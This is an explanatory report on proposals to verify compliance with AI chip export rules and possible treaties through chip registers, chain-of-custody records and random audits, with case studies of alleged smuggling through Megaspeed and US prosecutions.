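# Random audits of AI chips and tracking of chip ownership as checks on compliance

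## What the audits and the register are meant to show

Random audits and ownership tracking are two proposed ways to check whether holders of AI chips follow the rules governing those chips. An AI chip here means a data-center processor built to train and run neural networks, such as Nvidia's H100 or B300, and not a graphics card in a gaming computer. A register would track ownership by linking each chip's unique identity to its current owner and location. A verifier, which could be a regulator, an accredited auditor or an international body, would pick chips at random from the register and inspect them.

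Audits and a register are both needed because AI chips stay in use for years after their export is approved. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, can check the buyer, destination and declared purpose when it rules on a license, before the chips ship. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the annual failure rate of a heavily used data-center chip at about 5 percent, so most of a shipment would still be running after five years. In that time the owner can resell the chips, ship them across a border or rent them to someone BIS would have refused.

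Smugglers rely on this gap. In Transformer's September 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes the usual route. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, and the paperwork for this first sale may be in order. The smugglers then relabel the chips and send them on to China, and the shell company disappears.

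Some rules also cover conduct that can begin only after the sale. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 makes certain exports to China depend, among other things, on the final recipient screening out unauthorized remote users. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, requires a data center abroad to have a license when it starts to supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the original export was lawful. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the duty applies to whoever has the chips by then, even someone who took no part in the first transaction. To enforce such a rule, BIS has to be able to find out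 where the chips are and whom they serve, perhaps three years after the sale.

### Why check chips and not data or algorithms

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, and a government that wanted to control AI development could in principle monitor any of the three. Computing power is easier to monitor than the other two because it comes from chips, which are physical objects that can each be in only one place at a time. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy without leaving a trace, and they have no serial numbers and don't need a building.

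In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) gives several reasons why AI chips are practical to inspect. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The largest training runs keep hundreds or thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, which leaves a physical and logistical footprint that is hard to hide. Because the chips are so expensive and need so much power and cooling, data-center operators buy most of them, and these operators can keep records and receive inspectors. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features small enough for efficient training, so a verifier could start counting chips at a small number of factories. Many chips also have a serial number burned into them, which an inspector can read both on the chip itself and through software.

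Shavit points out that a training run for a socially useful model and one for a criminal purpose use the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Outsiders therefore cannot easily see what makes a run dangerous. Watching chips gives the verifier a starting point, but the verifier also needs evidence that connects a chip to the work it did.

Checks on chips also miss a good deal. Small models can do harm, and people can train them on a few consumer graphics cards. Once somebody has trained a large model, others can copy it undetectably and run it on ordinary hardware. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already shipped by early 2023, many without the security features that Shavit's scheme needs, and governments may be unable even to locate some of them. A verifier cannot hope to detect violations small enough to be carried out with this unmonitored computing power. The case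 for checking chips therefore depends on the most worrying work continuing to need a great many of them, and Shavit acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether it will.

### Two questions an audit can ask

An ownership check tests whether a listed chip is real, present and held by its registered owner. Its most natural use is to enforce an export license. If BIS has allowed a company in Malaysia to buy 2,000 chips on condition that they stay there, the inspector needs to confirm that a chosen chip exists, has the right serial number and has not gone to someone else. She does not need to know what programs ran on it.

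A usage check is meant to show what computation a chip has been doing. It would help enforce a rule such as a ban on training a model with more than an agreed number of arithmetic operations unless a regulator approves. A chip's location and owner don't show whether it was used to break such a rule. By Shavit's figures, 82 H100s working at full efficiency for a year could do all the computation that went into PaLM, a large Google language model of 2022. An owner with a thousand chips in a lawful, fully registered data center could do such a run on a small share of them. The inspector therefore needs some trace of past work. Shavit proposed weight snapshots, which are records, made at random moments, of the part of a neural network held in the chip's memory.

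A chip can pass one check and fail the other. An H100 that a reseller has moved to a forbidden country fails the ownership check even if it only runs weather forecasts there. An H100 that stays in its registered rack in Kuala Lumpur can pass the ownership check every year even if it is used at night for a forbidden training run.

An ownership check can verify some rules only in part. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar 2026), a guide for US policymakers from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates location, user and use. It counts as users both those who acquire chips and those who only get access to their computing power. An ownership check covers location and the first kind of user, but not a tenant who rents the chip from another continent. Compliance with the BIS rule of November 2026 depends largely on where the data center's customers,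 including such tenants, have their headquarters, which an inspector cannot learn from the chip. A verifier of this rule would also want the operator's customer records, and perhaps some evidence of use, since the rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops.

### Why the register and the inspections need each other

An inspector who finds a rack of H100s in a Johor warehouse learns very little unless she has a record of which chips should be there. According to CNAS, a primary problem in enforcing the chip controls was that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. A register provides this information, so an inspector can compare it with what she finds.

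The register also gives the verifier a list of chips to sample from. A random sample supports a conclusion about the whole stock only if every chip had a known chance of selection, which requires such a list. With the list, the sample can be small enough to be manageable. CNAS calculated that if 10,000 chips out of a million were not where they should be, 229 random inspections would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

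A register that nobody tests contains only what owners have declared, and an owner who has secretly sold chips has good reason to leave the entry unchanged. Shavit assumes an opponent who will break a rule only if he can go on looking compliant. A false entry helps him do that until someone asks to see the chip. Because he cannot predict which chips the verifier will request, keeping a few compliant ones ready to show is not enough. Shavit's design uses a single inspection to check both ownership and use. The inspector uses the serial number to confirm that the owner still has the right chip, then examines the evidence of how it was used. As in a financial audit, a refusal to cooperate would itself suggest guilt.

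Even with a register, random audits cannot detect chips that were never registered, because inspectors select chips from the register. Inspecting every listed chip would still not reveal a hidden stockpile. Shavit therefore wanted the records to start at the factory, with an unbroken chain of custody from there to the final owner. If chips or their precursors vanished on the way, the most recent holder would be responsible for them.

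### Where the proposal came from

The audits and the register were modelled on arms control. The same types of centrifuge can enrich uranium for civilian reactors or, if run for longer, for nuclear bombs, and since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check which of the two a country is doing. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for the same certainty about American ones. Shavit, then at Harvard, applied this approach to AI chips in a March 2023 paper. Others had already written about using computing power to govern AI, and Shavit cites Tim Hwang's 2018 work and a forthcoming study by Mauricio Baker on the lessons of nuclear verification. He combined random chip inspections with a register of chip owners and calculated how many chips an inspector would have to examine.

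He wanted rival governments, including the United States and China, to be able to verify limits on each other's largest training runs, with an international consortium keeping the directory for all of them. In the paper, he listed the technical problems that were still unsolved and presented solving them as enough to make the system work.

In October 2023 two studies adopted the directory and the random draw for the narrower purpose of countering chip smuggling. *AI chip smuggling into China*, an IAPS report by Grunewald and Aird (2023), asked how many controlled chips China-linked buyers could obtain if they made a serious effort. It considers two routes: many shell companies could place small orders with distributors, or a few front companies could run real cloud services and buy in bulk. Grunewald and Aird had high confidence in two of their six recommendations to US policymakers, a larger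 budget for BIS and a register of the current owners of controlled chips outside the United States. They proposed that the register could support random inspections, in person or by mail, among other uses. Later that month Grunewald and Tim Fist, whom Shavit thanks for help with his paper, worked out such an inspection program for CNAS. Every two weeks BIS would randomly select a set of chip identities and give the owners short notice to present those chips.

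The change of purpose made the scheme much easier to carry out. The CNAS version checks only who owns the chips, so it needs no new firmware and no access to training data, and a single national agency could start it with the powers it uses for export licenses. But it gives up Shavit's main aim, which was to check what the chips are used to train, so a country could pass every inspection and still train any model it wanted.

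In 2023, estimates of how much smuggling such a program would face were largely guesswork. Grunewald and Aird expected hundreds of controlled chips to reach China that year. They estimated that a determined effort could bring in about 5,500 in 2025, with a range from 150 to 200,000. Later reporting suggests that the central figure was too low. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $40,000 a chip, the price CNAS used in its budget, that would be about 25,000 chips, or fewer if the $1 billion included whole servers or a smuggler's markup.

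### Practice at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no government or international body appears to keep a comprehensive register of AI chips or to pick chips at random from one for inspection. One existing partial measure is the end-use check, a visit or inquiry by BIS to confirm that an exported item is with the declared user for the declared purpose. CNAS counted about 1,000 of these checks in 2021, nine-tenths of them after shipment. That was before the AI chip controls, so the count is weak evidence of how often BIS checks chips now. Avellar's guide still recommends on-site inspection mainly for high-risk exports, because of the cost. Such targeted checks can confirm a suspicion, but BIS cannot use them to work out what share of all exported chips has gone missing.

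Prosecutors have brought several chip-smuggling cases. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports two that a congressional committee cited in March 2026. One is a November 2025 indictment over chips allegedly sent to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In the other, prosecutors charged three people that March with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. These are allegations, and they cover only the diversion that investigators uncovered.

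The BIS rule of November 2026 will produce some of the data that a register would hold. It requires licenses for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with US headquarters if regular reports are filed. Law firms disagree about who must file them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the recipients must report every month, while Morrison Foerster assigns the reporting to the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips. Congress may add to this with the Chip Security Act, which was close to passage but not yet law in early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

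The closest thing to a working register is Fleet Intelligence, a tool from the chipmaker Nvidia that verifies what chips a cloud provider has and where they are. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some providers outside the United States to use the tool for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* gives the company's figure of more than 100,000 chips covered. Earlier that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, enrollment was still voluntary for anyone not seeking official partner status, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. Even if all 100,000 chips were abroad, they would be only about a tenth of the million exported controlled chips that CNAS estimated were in circulation in 2023.

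## Recording every chip from factory to first owner

Inspectors choose chips from the register, so it matters when in a chip's life the entries begin. An H100 passes through several companies before a data center switches it on. Each company keeps its own records, so a register would mostly connect existing records.

### The route of one chip

Nvidia designs the H100 chip but owns no chip factories. Each H100 starts on a silicon wafer, a disc 30 centimeters across, in a factory owned by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC keeps the wafer through months of processing and tracks it by number in its production software. A register would add a count of finished wafers for each AI chip design, confirmed by someone other than TSMC.

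Machines then test the wafer and saw it into dies, the small rectangles that each become one chip. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of the H100's size, and some fail the test. The factory keeps a map of the positions that passed. A register would also need to list the failures, with proof that they were destroyed. If an employee could falsely record one die in a hundred as scrap, about 6,000 dies from 10,000 wafers would go untracked.

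A packaging plant mounts the die beside stacks of fast memory, which the chip needs to run a large neural network. TSMC does much of this work itself, but other companies also package chips, and Shavit notes that the plants for these later steps are less concentrated than the wafer factories. The packager already keeps batch records for quality control. The register would also require it to sign for the dies it receives and account for each one as a finished chip, a reject or stock.

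Next, a contract manufacturer solders the chip to a circuit board, and a company such as Supermicro or Dell builds the board into a server. One Supermicro model holds eight H100s. A register would record which chip went into which machine, based on the builder's invoices for the boards and its parts list for each server.

Servers may then pass through several layers of distributors and resellers before they reach an AI lab or a cloud provider, according to a second CNAS working paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Major vendors already track the sales and distribution of each product in software, so Grunewald and Aird expected reporting to BIS to take only about one full-time employee per exporting company. But CNAS found that exporters see little of what happens further down their distribution networks. A reseller's next sale leaves an invoice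 and perhaps a customs declaration, but nobody combines these with the vendor's data, so a register would be most useful for tracking these later sales.

At the first data center, the operator enters the server in its own inventory. If the export needed a license, the application lists an intended user and location, and a bill amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would require license holders to report credible information that a chip is not at that location. A register would record who took delivery and, separately, who runs the building. These are often different companies. Grunewald and Aird note that in 2023 Microsoft housed the thousands of Nvidia chips that OpenAI used.

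Between the last factory test and the data center, a chip spends most of its time in a box without power. Avellar warns that delay-based location checks, which estimate a chip's distance from how fast it responds to a trusted server, reveal little during shipping and warehousing. For this part of the route, a verifier has to rely on signed handovers and physical inspections of the boxes' contents.

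### What each identifier proves

The simplest identifier is a serial number printed on a chip's package, its board or the server case. An inspector can read it with the power off and compare it with an invoice. A match doesn't prove that the hardware is what was invoiced, because someone could have moved the label from another item.

An identity number in the silicon is harder to separate from the chip than one marked on its case. During production, the manufacturer can write the number into the die by permanently altering tiny fuses, and software can read it later. But the number isn't secret, so anyone who has read it could program a counterfeit chip, or the software that reports the number, to give the same one.

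A cryptographic key removes this weakness. The manufacturer places a secret key in each chip, where ordinary software cannot read it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. A check then takes three steps:

1. The verifier sends the chip a new random number, *r*.
2. The chip computes a signature, *s* = Sign(secret key, *r*), and returns it.
3. The verifier uses the public key to check that *s* belongs to *r*.

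Only something that holds the secret key can produce a valid *s*, and a recording of an earlier answer is useless because *r* is new each time. Such a signed answer, a form of attestation, proves that the chip with this key was switched on and reachable when the verifier asked, but not who owns the chip or what building it is in.

Avellar says that existing chips have attestation capabilities. Attestation is reliable only while a chip's key stays secret, and Shavit warns of side-channel attacks, which work out a key from physical traces such as the chip's power use. A rival government would also have to trust the company that installed the key. Shavit proposes publishing the design of the security component so that outsiders can look for backdoors. Google has produced one such open design, OpenTitan, and by 2023 Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to build in another component, Caliptra.

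A register must also handle older chips. A draft reporting rule in CNAS's 2025 paper would require the most tamper-resistant identifier an inspector can find on the device. That may be a key on one product and a printed number on another, so the register should record which kind of identifier it holds for each chip. Otherwise an inspector could mistake a matching printed number for strong evidence.

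### Chips, boards, servers and racks

Companies sell AI chips inside larger equipment. The board and the server each have a serial number, and the operator usually labels the rack. Registering only the server would be the easy option, because its serial number is on the invoice and an inspector can read it from the aisle.

But a register of servers misses chips replaced during routine repairs. If a chip fails and a technician swaps in a board with a different chip, the server keeps its number, so the register shows no change, although one registered chip has left and an unregistered one may have arrived. CNAS assumed in 2023 that 5 percent of chips fail each year. At that rate, and if failures are independent, the chance that an eight-chip server loses at least one chip in a year is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. Once repaired, those servers would no longer match their original parts lists.

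The remedy is to give every chip its own entry, which records the board, server and rack it has been in, with dates. While a server is running, software can read the identities of all the chips inside and update their entries. Replacing a chip during a repair would then change two entries, one for the removed chip and one for its replacement. The removed chip needs a new status, such as "returned to manufacturer" or "destroyed", because someone could otherwise sell a chip and report it as "faulty".

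### Shavit's chain of custody and the later proposals

In Shavit's design, an international consortium would monitor production lines at wafer factories and count the wafers they produce, perhaps using continuous video of key machines, an idea he takes from Baker's study. Governments would track sales of lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits on wafers, to find out about new factories. Wafers, and later the dies cut from them, would move by secure, verifiable transport from one recorded holder to the next, until the consortium enters the finished chip and its final owner in the directory.

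Shavit's rule makes the most recent holder answer for missing chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar chain of custody and argues that it gives every company involved a strong reason to detect and discourage diversion. A packager that signs for 1,000 dies but receives only 998 becomes responsible for the missing two, so it will count before it signs. The rule is strongest at the start of the chain, where the holders are large companies with factories to lose, and weaker near the end, where the last holder may be a shell company that no longer exists.

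The registers that IAPS and CNAS proposed begin much later, at export. Grunewald and Aird would have BIS require a report from anyone who exports AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. The report would list the chips' serial numbers or more secure identifiers, their models, the end user and the facilities meant to house them. CNAS's 2023 version also requires reports when chips are resold, destroyed or lost. Neither register covers wafers, dies or chips that stay in the United States, so a chip smuggled directly out of an American warehouse would have no entry to check it against.

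CNAS's 2025 draft is even more limited, because it is meant to work without new money or new legal powers for BIS. It requires a report only when more than 100 items change owner or location within three months and a foreign place or company is involved. The previous owner must file the report by the end of the following month. Because the draft counts items, an exporter could move 800 H100s abroad in three months without reporting any of them if an eight-chip server is one item. Counting the chips inside each item would fix this.

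A register could also start with declarations from chip owners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a system in which chip owners and data-center operators tell a central regulator what chips they have and where, and rates it highly feasible in less than a year. This is probably the only way to list chips sold before any register existed, but it relies on the owners' word. For new chips, a count at the factory is worth the extra trouble because it gives the verifier a total that doesn't come from the owners.

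### How far concentration helps

The case for starting at the factory is that few companies make AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes tracking each chip from fabrication to destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. It considers this more manageable than tracking goods with many producers, and relies on the same 2023 count of advanced factories as Shavit. TSMC alone made more than 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

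Only a few companies sell the chips, too. CNAS put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 percent in 2025. A year earlier, the research group Convergence Analysis had put the combined share of Nvidia and AMD at over 95 percent, and concluded that the US government could register chips at manufacture by working with only two or three American vendors. More companies assemble the servers. CNAS names Supermicro as the server maker that brings Nvidia the most revenue, and mentions the Chinese company Inspur as an Nvidia partner. Dell and others also build servers.

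These figures support the claim that the total is easy to count, but they do not show that it is easy to learn who gets the chips. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, even though manufacturing is the most concentrated step in the chain. An observer at the factory could have counted every chip correctly, and the register would still have listed a front company as the customer.

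The first entry therefore needs a check on who ordered the wafers. US export rules from January 2025 partly provided this check. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that even exports to the most trusted countries required an approved or authorized chip designer, which let BIS see more of a factory's customers. The Trump administration has since stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

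A register built from vendors' sales reports would also miss chips that are never sold. Convergence Analysis observed in 2024 that most other designers of AI chips kept them in their own data centers and sold cloud access. A count at the factory would include these chips.

Chinese production is the largest exception. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman who opposes the new chip bills, says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The column gives no source for the figure, and a count of chips doesn't show their total computing power. An American register would cover none of these chips. That matters little for export control, which only requires knowing what happened to American chips. But a treaty on training runs would need China to admit observers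 to its own factories, and the small number of factories in Taiwan would not make that easier.

### Who runs it, and what an entry contains

The manufacturer could run the register. It already has the serial numbers and installs the keys, and it would need no new law to start. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows that a company can build such a tool. But the manufacturer may have little incentive to keep thorough records, because they could document its own bad sales. CNAS argues that current law encourages exporters to know as little as possible about who ends up with their chips, since criminal liability requires a willful violation.

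A government can compel reports and punish false ones. According to Grunewald and Aird, BIS has required similar reports before, under a 1996 rule on exports of high-performance computers that is no longer in use. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a clear legal basis for requiring them. The version introduced in May 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would allow but not require the Secretary of Commerce to record the location and current end user of each covered product, and to make license holders supply that information. The final text may differ.

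American authority is weakest when one foreign company sells to another. Convergence Analysis thought that requiring transfer reports worldwide would take a drastic expansion of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States controls some goods made abroad with American technology. It expected allies to object to the surveillance. An international body would avoid that objection, and it is the only one of these arrangements that rival governments might accept for checking each other. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes recording every high-performance AI chip in a central international registry from the moment of manufacture, and notes that countries with limited regulatory capacity may need money or technical help. Such a body could not be set up until governments agreed on a treaty. For export control, the most practical arrangement is probably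 a register that BIS runs with data from the manufacturers.

BIS would also have to decide which chips to include. The Chip Security Act follows existing export classes, which helps because companies already classify their products that way. CNAS suggested in 2023 that BIS could exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market. This would spare universities and small firms some paperwork. However, a smuggler could place many small orders, so it would be safer to exempt small buyers from routine inspection but still record their chips.

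The table shows an invented entry. Most of the fields come from CNAS's 2025 draft, and the declared purpose comes from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. The previous holder, the last confirmation, and the links to board and server are added here because they are needed for the chain of custody.

| Field | Invented example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Burned-in number 48-0071-9926, with public key | Finding and testing the chip |
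| Product and export class | Nvidia H100, class 3A090 | Showing which rules apply |
| Installed in | Board B-20417, server S-88105, since October 9, 2026 | Finding the chip in the building |
| Owner | Example Cloud, Kuala Lumpur, with address and telephone number | Naming who must present it |
| Site operator | Example Hosting, Johor, with address and telephone number | Naming who can open the rack |
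| Previous holder | Example Distribution, Singapore | Tracing a loss back |
| Transfer | Began October 2, completed October 9, 2026 | Showing who was responsible on a given day |
| Status | In service, not declared lost | Separating losses from false entries |
| Declared purpose | Rental to cloud customers | Comparing with later evidence of use |
| Last confirmed | Signed answer from the chip, October 10, 2026 | Showing how old the evidence is |

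The details of the owner and site operator are the most useful for an inspection and also the most sensitive. The declared purpose is the least reliable entry, because the owner can write anything there and nothing about the chip confirms it.

A BIS rule of January 2026 already requires H200-class chips bound for China to go first to a third party in the United States that verifies their performance (govinfo, 2026). That laboratory could also read each chip's identity and create its entry. This would cover few chips for now, since Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s.

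### Commercial secrets

A competitor who saw a complete register would learn how many chips a company has bought, which models they are, and where they are. Grunewald and Aird expected cloud providers to object to so much central monitoring. They replied that almost all the owners are businesses and that the US government already tracks other dangerous goods, such as devices containing radioactive material. This addresses the complaint that the monitoring is excessive, but a company that accepts the monitoring may still fear a leak.

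One way to reduce that risk is to limit who can read which entries. An owner could see only its own, and an inspector only those for chips drawn in the current round. A small staff would work with the full list, and everyone else would get totals by country. CNAS's 2025 draft is careless about this, since it has companies email spreadsheets to BIS, an agency whose technology Avellar calls outdated. The Chip Security Act as introduced directs the Secretary to prioritize confidentiality, but this appears in the passage on later security mechanisms, not the one on the record of owners.

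Hashing offers stronger protection. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string from which nobody can compute the record, and any change to the record changes the string. Shavit uses hashes to keep training records confidential, and a register could do the same. The owner would deposit only the hash of each entry. If the verifier drew that hash, the owner would have to reveal the entry, and the verifier would hash it again to confirm that nobody had altered it since the deposit.

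The owner must add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and keep that number secret until an inspection, because serial numbers are easy to guess. If they have 13 digits, there are 10¹³ possibilities, and a computer that tries ten billion hashes a second would get through them all in about 17 minutes.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites a proposal to record chip serial numbers on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties keep copies of. No single party could then quietly rewrite an entry, but an entry that was false from the start would also be permanent.

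Hashes also hide information that the verifier may need. Grunewald and Aird expected a register to help BIS notice large concentrations of chips. If a little-known company in Johor took delivery of 5,000 H100s, BIS would want to know that week, but a list of hashes would not show it. Hashed entries are therefore better suited to a treaty between rivals, who would otherwise refuse to list their chips at all, than to export control.

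## Keeping ownership records true after the first sale

If a chip's owner sells it, leases it out, moves it to another building or goes bankrupt, its entry in the register will be out of date until someone reports the change. Once many entries are out of date, an inspector who finds a chip missing cannot tell whether it was smuggled or the records are wrong.

### Who should report a change

Existing proposals cover only some of these events. Under CNAS's 2025 draft, a transfer can go unreported for weeks, long enough for a chip to cross several borders. The duties below would be stricter, with short deadlines when a chip could leave the country and longer ones when only the paperwork changes.

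| Event | Who reports, and when | What closes the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | Seller before shipping, buyer within a week of delivery | Matching reports, then a signed answer from the chip and a location check at the new site |
| Lease of the hardware | Owner, before the handover and again when the lease ends | The lease, plus the new holder's confirmation that it has the chips |
| Relocation | Site operator, a week before a move abroad or within a week of a domestic one | Shipping record, then a signed answer and a location check |
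| Repair and replacement | Site operator, in a monthly batch | Manufacturer's receipt for the old chip and a signed answer from the new one |
| Scrapping | Last owner, within a month | Recycler's record of each chip's identity, with a verifier present for some batches |
| Insolvency | Administrator, within two weeks of appointment | A count of the chips, then a resale report for each buyer |
| New parent company | Owner, before the deal if the parent comes from a restricted country, otherwise within a month | Company-registry extract and a full ownership chart |

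Both the seller and the buyer must report a resale, because otherwise a dishonest seller could name any buyer. An invented buyer won't confirm the sale, so the chip stays under the seller's name and the seller has to explain where it went. Shavit's chain of custody gives packagers and distributors the same incentive to report honestly.

Scrapping is harder to prove. A destroyed chip cannot respond to a challenge, so the verifier has to trust a recycler's certificate, and an owner who has secretly sold the chip has good reason to buy a false one. It would help if the recycler read each chip's identity before shredding it and the verifier watched some batches being shredded, without announcing the visits in advance.

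When a company becomes insolvent, the managers who should have reported earlier changes in chip ownership may be gone, and the administrator's job is to sell the chips for as much as possible. But the administrator also has to list everything the company owns and has no reason to hide what the old managers sold, so the resulting inventory may be the most reliable count ever made of the company's chips.

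### How many entries a large owner would change

Repairs produce the steadiest flow of changes to ownership records. CNAS assumed for planning that 5 percent of chips fail each year, but this is not a measured rate. At that rate, an owner with 100,000 chips would have 5,000 failures a year. Each failure requires changes to two entries, so the owner would make 10,000 changes a year, or about 27 a day. The yearly total would be 4,000 at a 2 percent failure rate and 20,000 at 10 percent.

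Repair practice matters as much as the failure rate. If technicians replace a whole eight-chip board when one chip fails, each repair changes 16 entries, and the yearly total rises to about 80,000. Many of the removed chips would still work, and the manufacturer might send them to another customer, so each would need an entry that continues through the repair and afterward.

There are too many changes to record by hand, but software can handle most of them by comparing the chips in each running server with the register every night. Without this check, small oversights add up. If the owner fails to report one repair in 25, 200 chips that have left the building stay on its list each year. After five years there are 1,000, or 1 percent of the owner's chips, the same share that the 229 inspections in CNAS's example were meant to detect. An inspector would then find as many chips missing as the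 audit was designed to catch, even if nobody had smuggled any.

Other events change many entries at once but need only one report. Moving a cluster of 10,000 chips, for example, is one relocation. A takeover of the owner would change the parent company for all 100,000 chips. The register should therefore keep a separate record for each company that names its parent, and link every chip to its owner's record, so that one correction updates all the chips.

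### The owner, the holder, the parent and the remote user

Even an owner who reports everything on time may leave out other companies that matter. One H100 could involve four companies in four countries: the legal owner, which has title to the chip; the physical holder, which runs the building it sits in; a controlling parent, which can tell the owner what to do; and a remote user, which sends work to the chip over a network.

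Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore, shows how an ownership register could list the right owner and still be incomplete. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, traces the company to an offshore unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, created in Singapore in 2023. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga wrote that Megaspeed had imported over $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. They called it a spin-off of a Chinese government-owned cloud company, a stronger claim than Shilov's. Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed has ties to China.

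Even if a register had correctly listed Megaspeed as the owner of every server it bought, an inspector could not have used it to find out which company's building to visit. HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches* links to a report that Indonesian police found empty server racks when they raided a Megaspeed subsidiary. Empty racks don't prove that chips were ever there, but with an up-to-date entry for the site operator, the police would have known how many chips to expect.

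The entries would also have left out any parent company in China, even though the legality of a sale can depend on the parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a license to supply AI chips to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company is elsewhere. BIS introduced that requirement in November 2023. An entry that reads "Megaspeed, Singapore" doesn't show whether the requirement applied.

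Remote use of chips is even harder to detect from a register of owners. According to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, US authorities are examining whether data centers abroad gave Chinese companies access to advanced Nvidia chips they could not import. Such access would not have changed the chips' owner, location or serial numbers.

None of this is proven. In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the US Commerce and Justice Departments said Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but Mint reports the departments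 have disclosed no charges.

Police in Singapore found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, HeadTopics reports. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and the government has barred her from returning. Investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that Huang left in August 2025.

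A register would at least have let BIS look up all the chips listed under Megaspeed's name as soon as it became suspicious of the company. Instead, Commerce investigated for months before asking Nvidia who had sold chips to Megaspeed, and Nvidia may not have known who made the indirect sales.

### Paper trails in three prosecutions

Three criminal cases give more detail about paperwork, although most of it comes from prosecutors. One is the Tampa case, the November 2025 indictment over chips that allegedly went to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) summarizes the charges. Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their Florida company, Janford Realtor, as a front to buy Nvidia chips. Despite its name, the company never took part in a real-estate transaction.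 A third defendant, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied chips through an Alabama electronics company he ran.

The indictment describes fake contracts, false paperwork and more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. The defendants allegedly exported 400 A100s, older Nvidia AI chips, between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

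A register that covered domestic sales would have shown an anomaly when Raymond's company passed chips to Janford, a real-estate company with no obvious data center to put them in. But IAPS and CNAS proposed a register that begins at export, which would not have recorded that sale because both companies were in the United States. If the 400 A100s left in eight-chip servers, the export would have counted as 50 items, below the 100-item threshold in CNAS's 2025 draft.

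EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports guilty pleas and judgments among its five cases, but on December 1 it still presented the account of Janford as the prosecutors' allegation. It also describes the Houston case, in which prosecutors allege that a US warehouse removed Nvidia's markings from goods and relabeled them SANDKYAN, a nonexistent brand. This appears to be the investigation that Cotton and Huizenga call Operation Gatekeeper. In their account, the smugglers bought the chips through straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for someone else.

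If the straw purchaser was a plausible company, the sale to it might have looked normal. The problem would have shown later, when the goods went to the warehouse and never reached a data center. Relabeling doesn't change the identity built into a chip, but a customs officer who sees a box of SANDKYAN equipment has no reason to look up an Nvidia chip. A register could instead flag delivered chips that haven't passed a first location check at the declared site by a deadline, perhaps 60 days after delivery. Some honest buyers would miss the deadline because chips can sit in storage until a building has power, so someone would have to call or visit before drawing conclusions.

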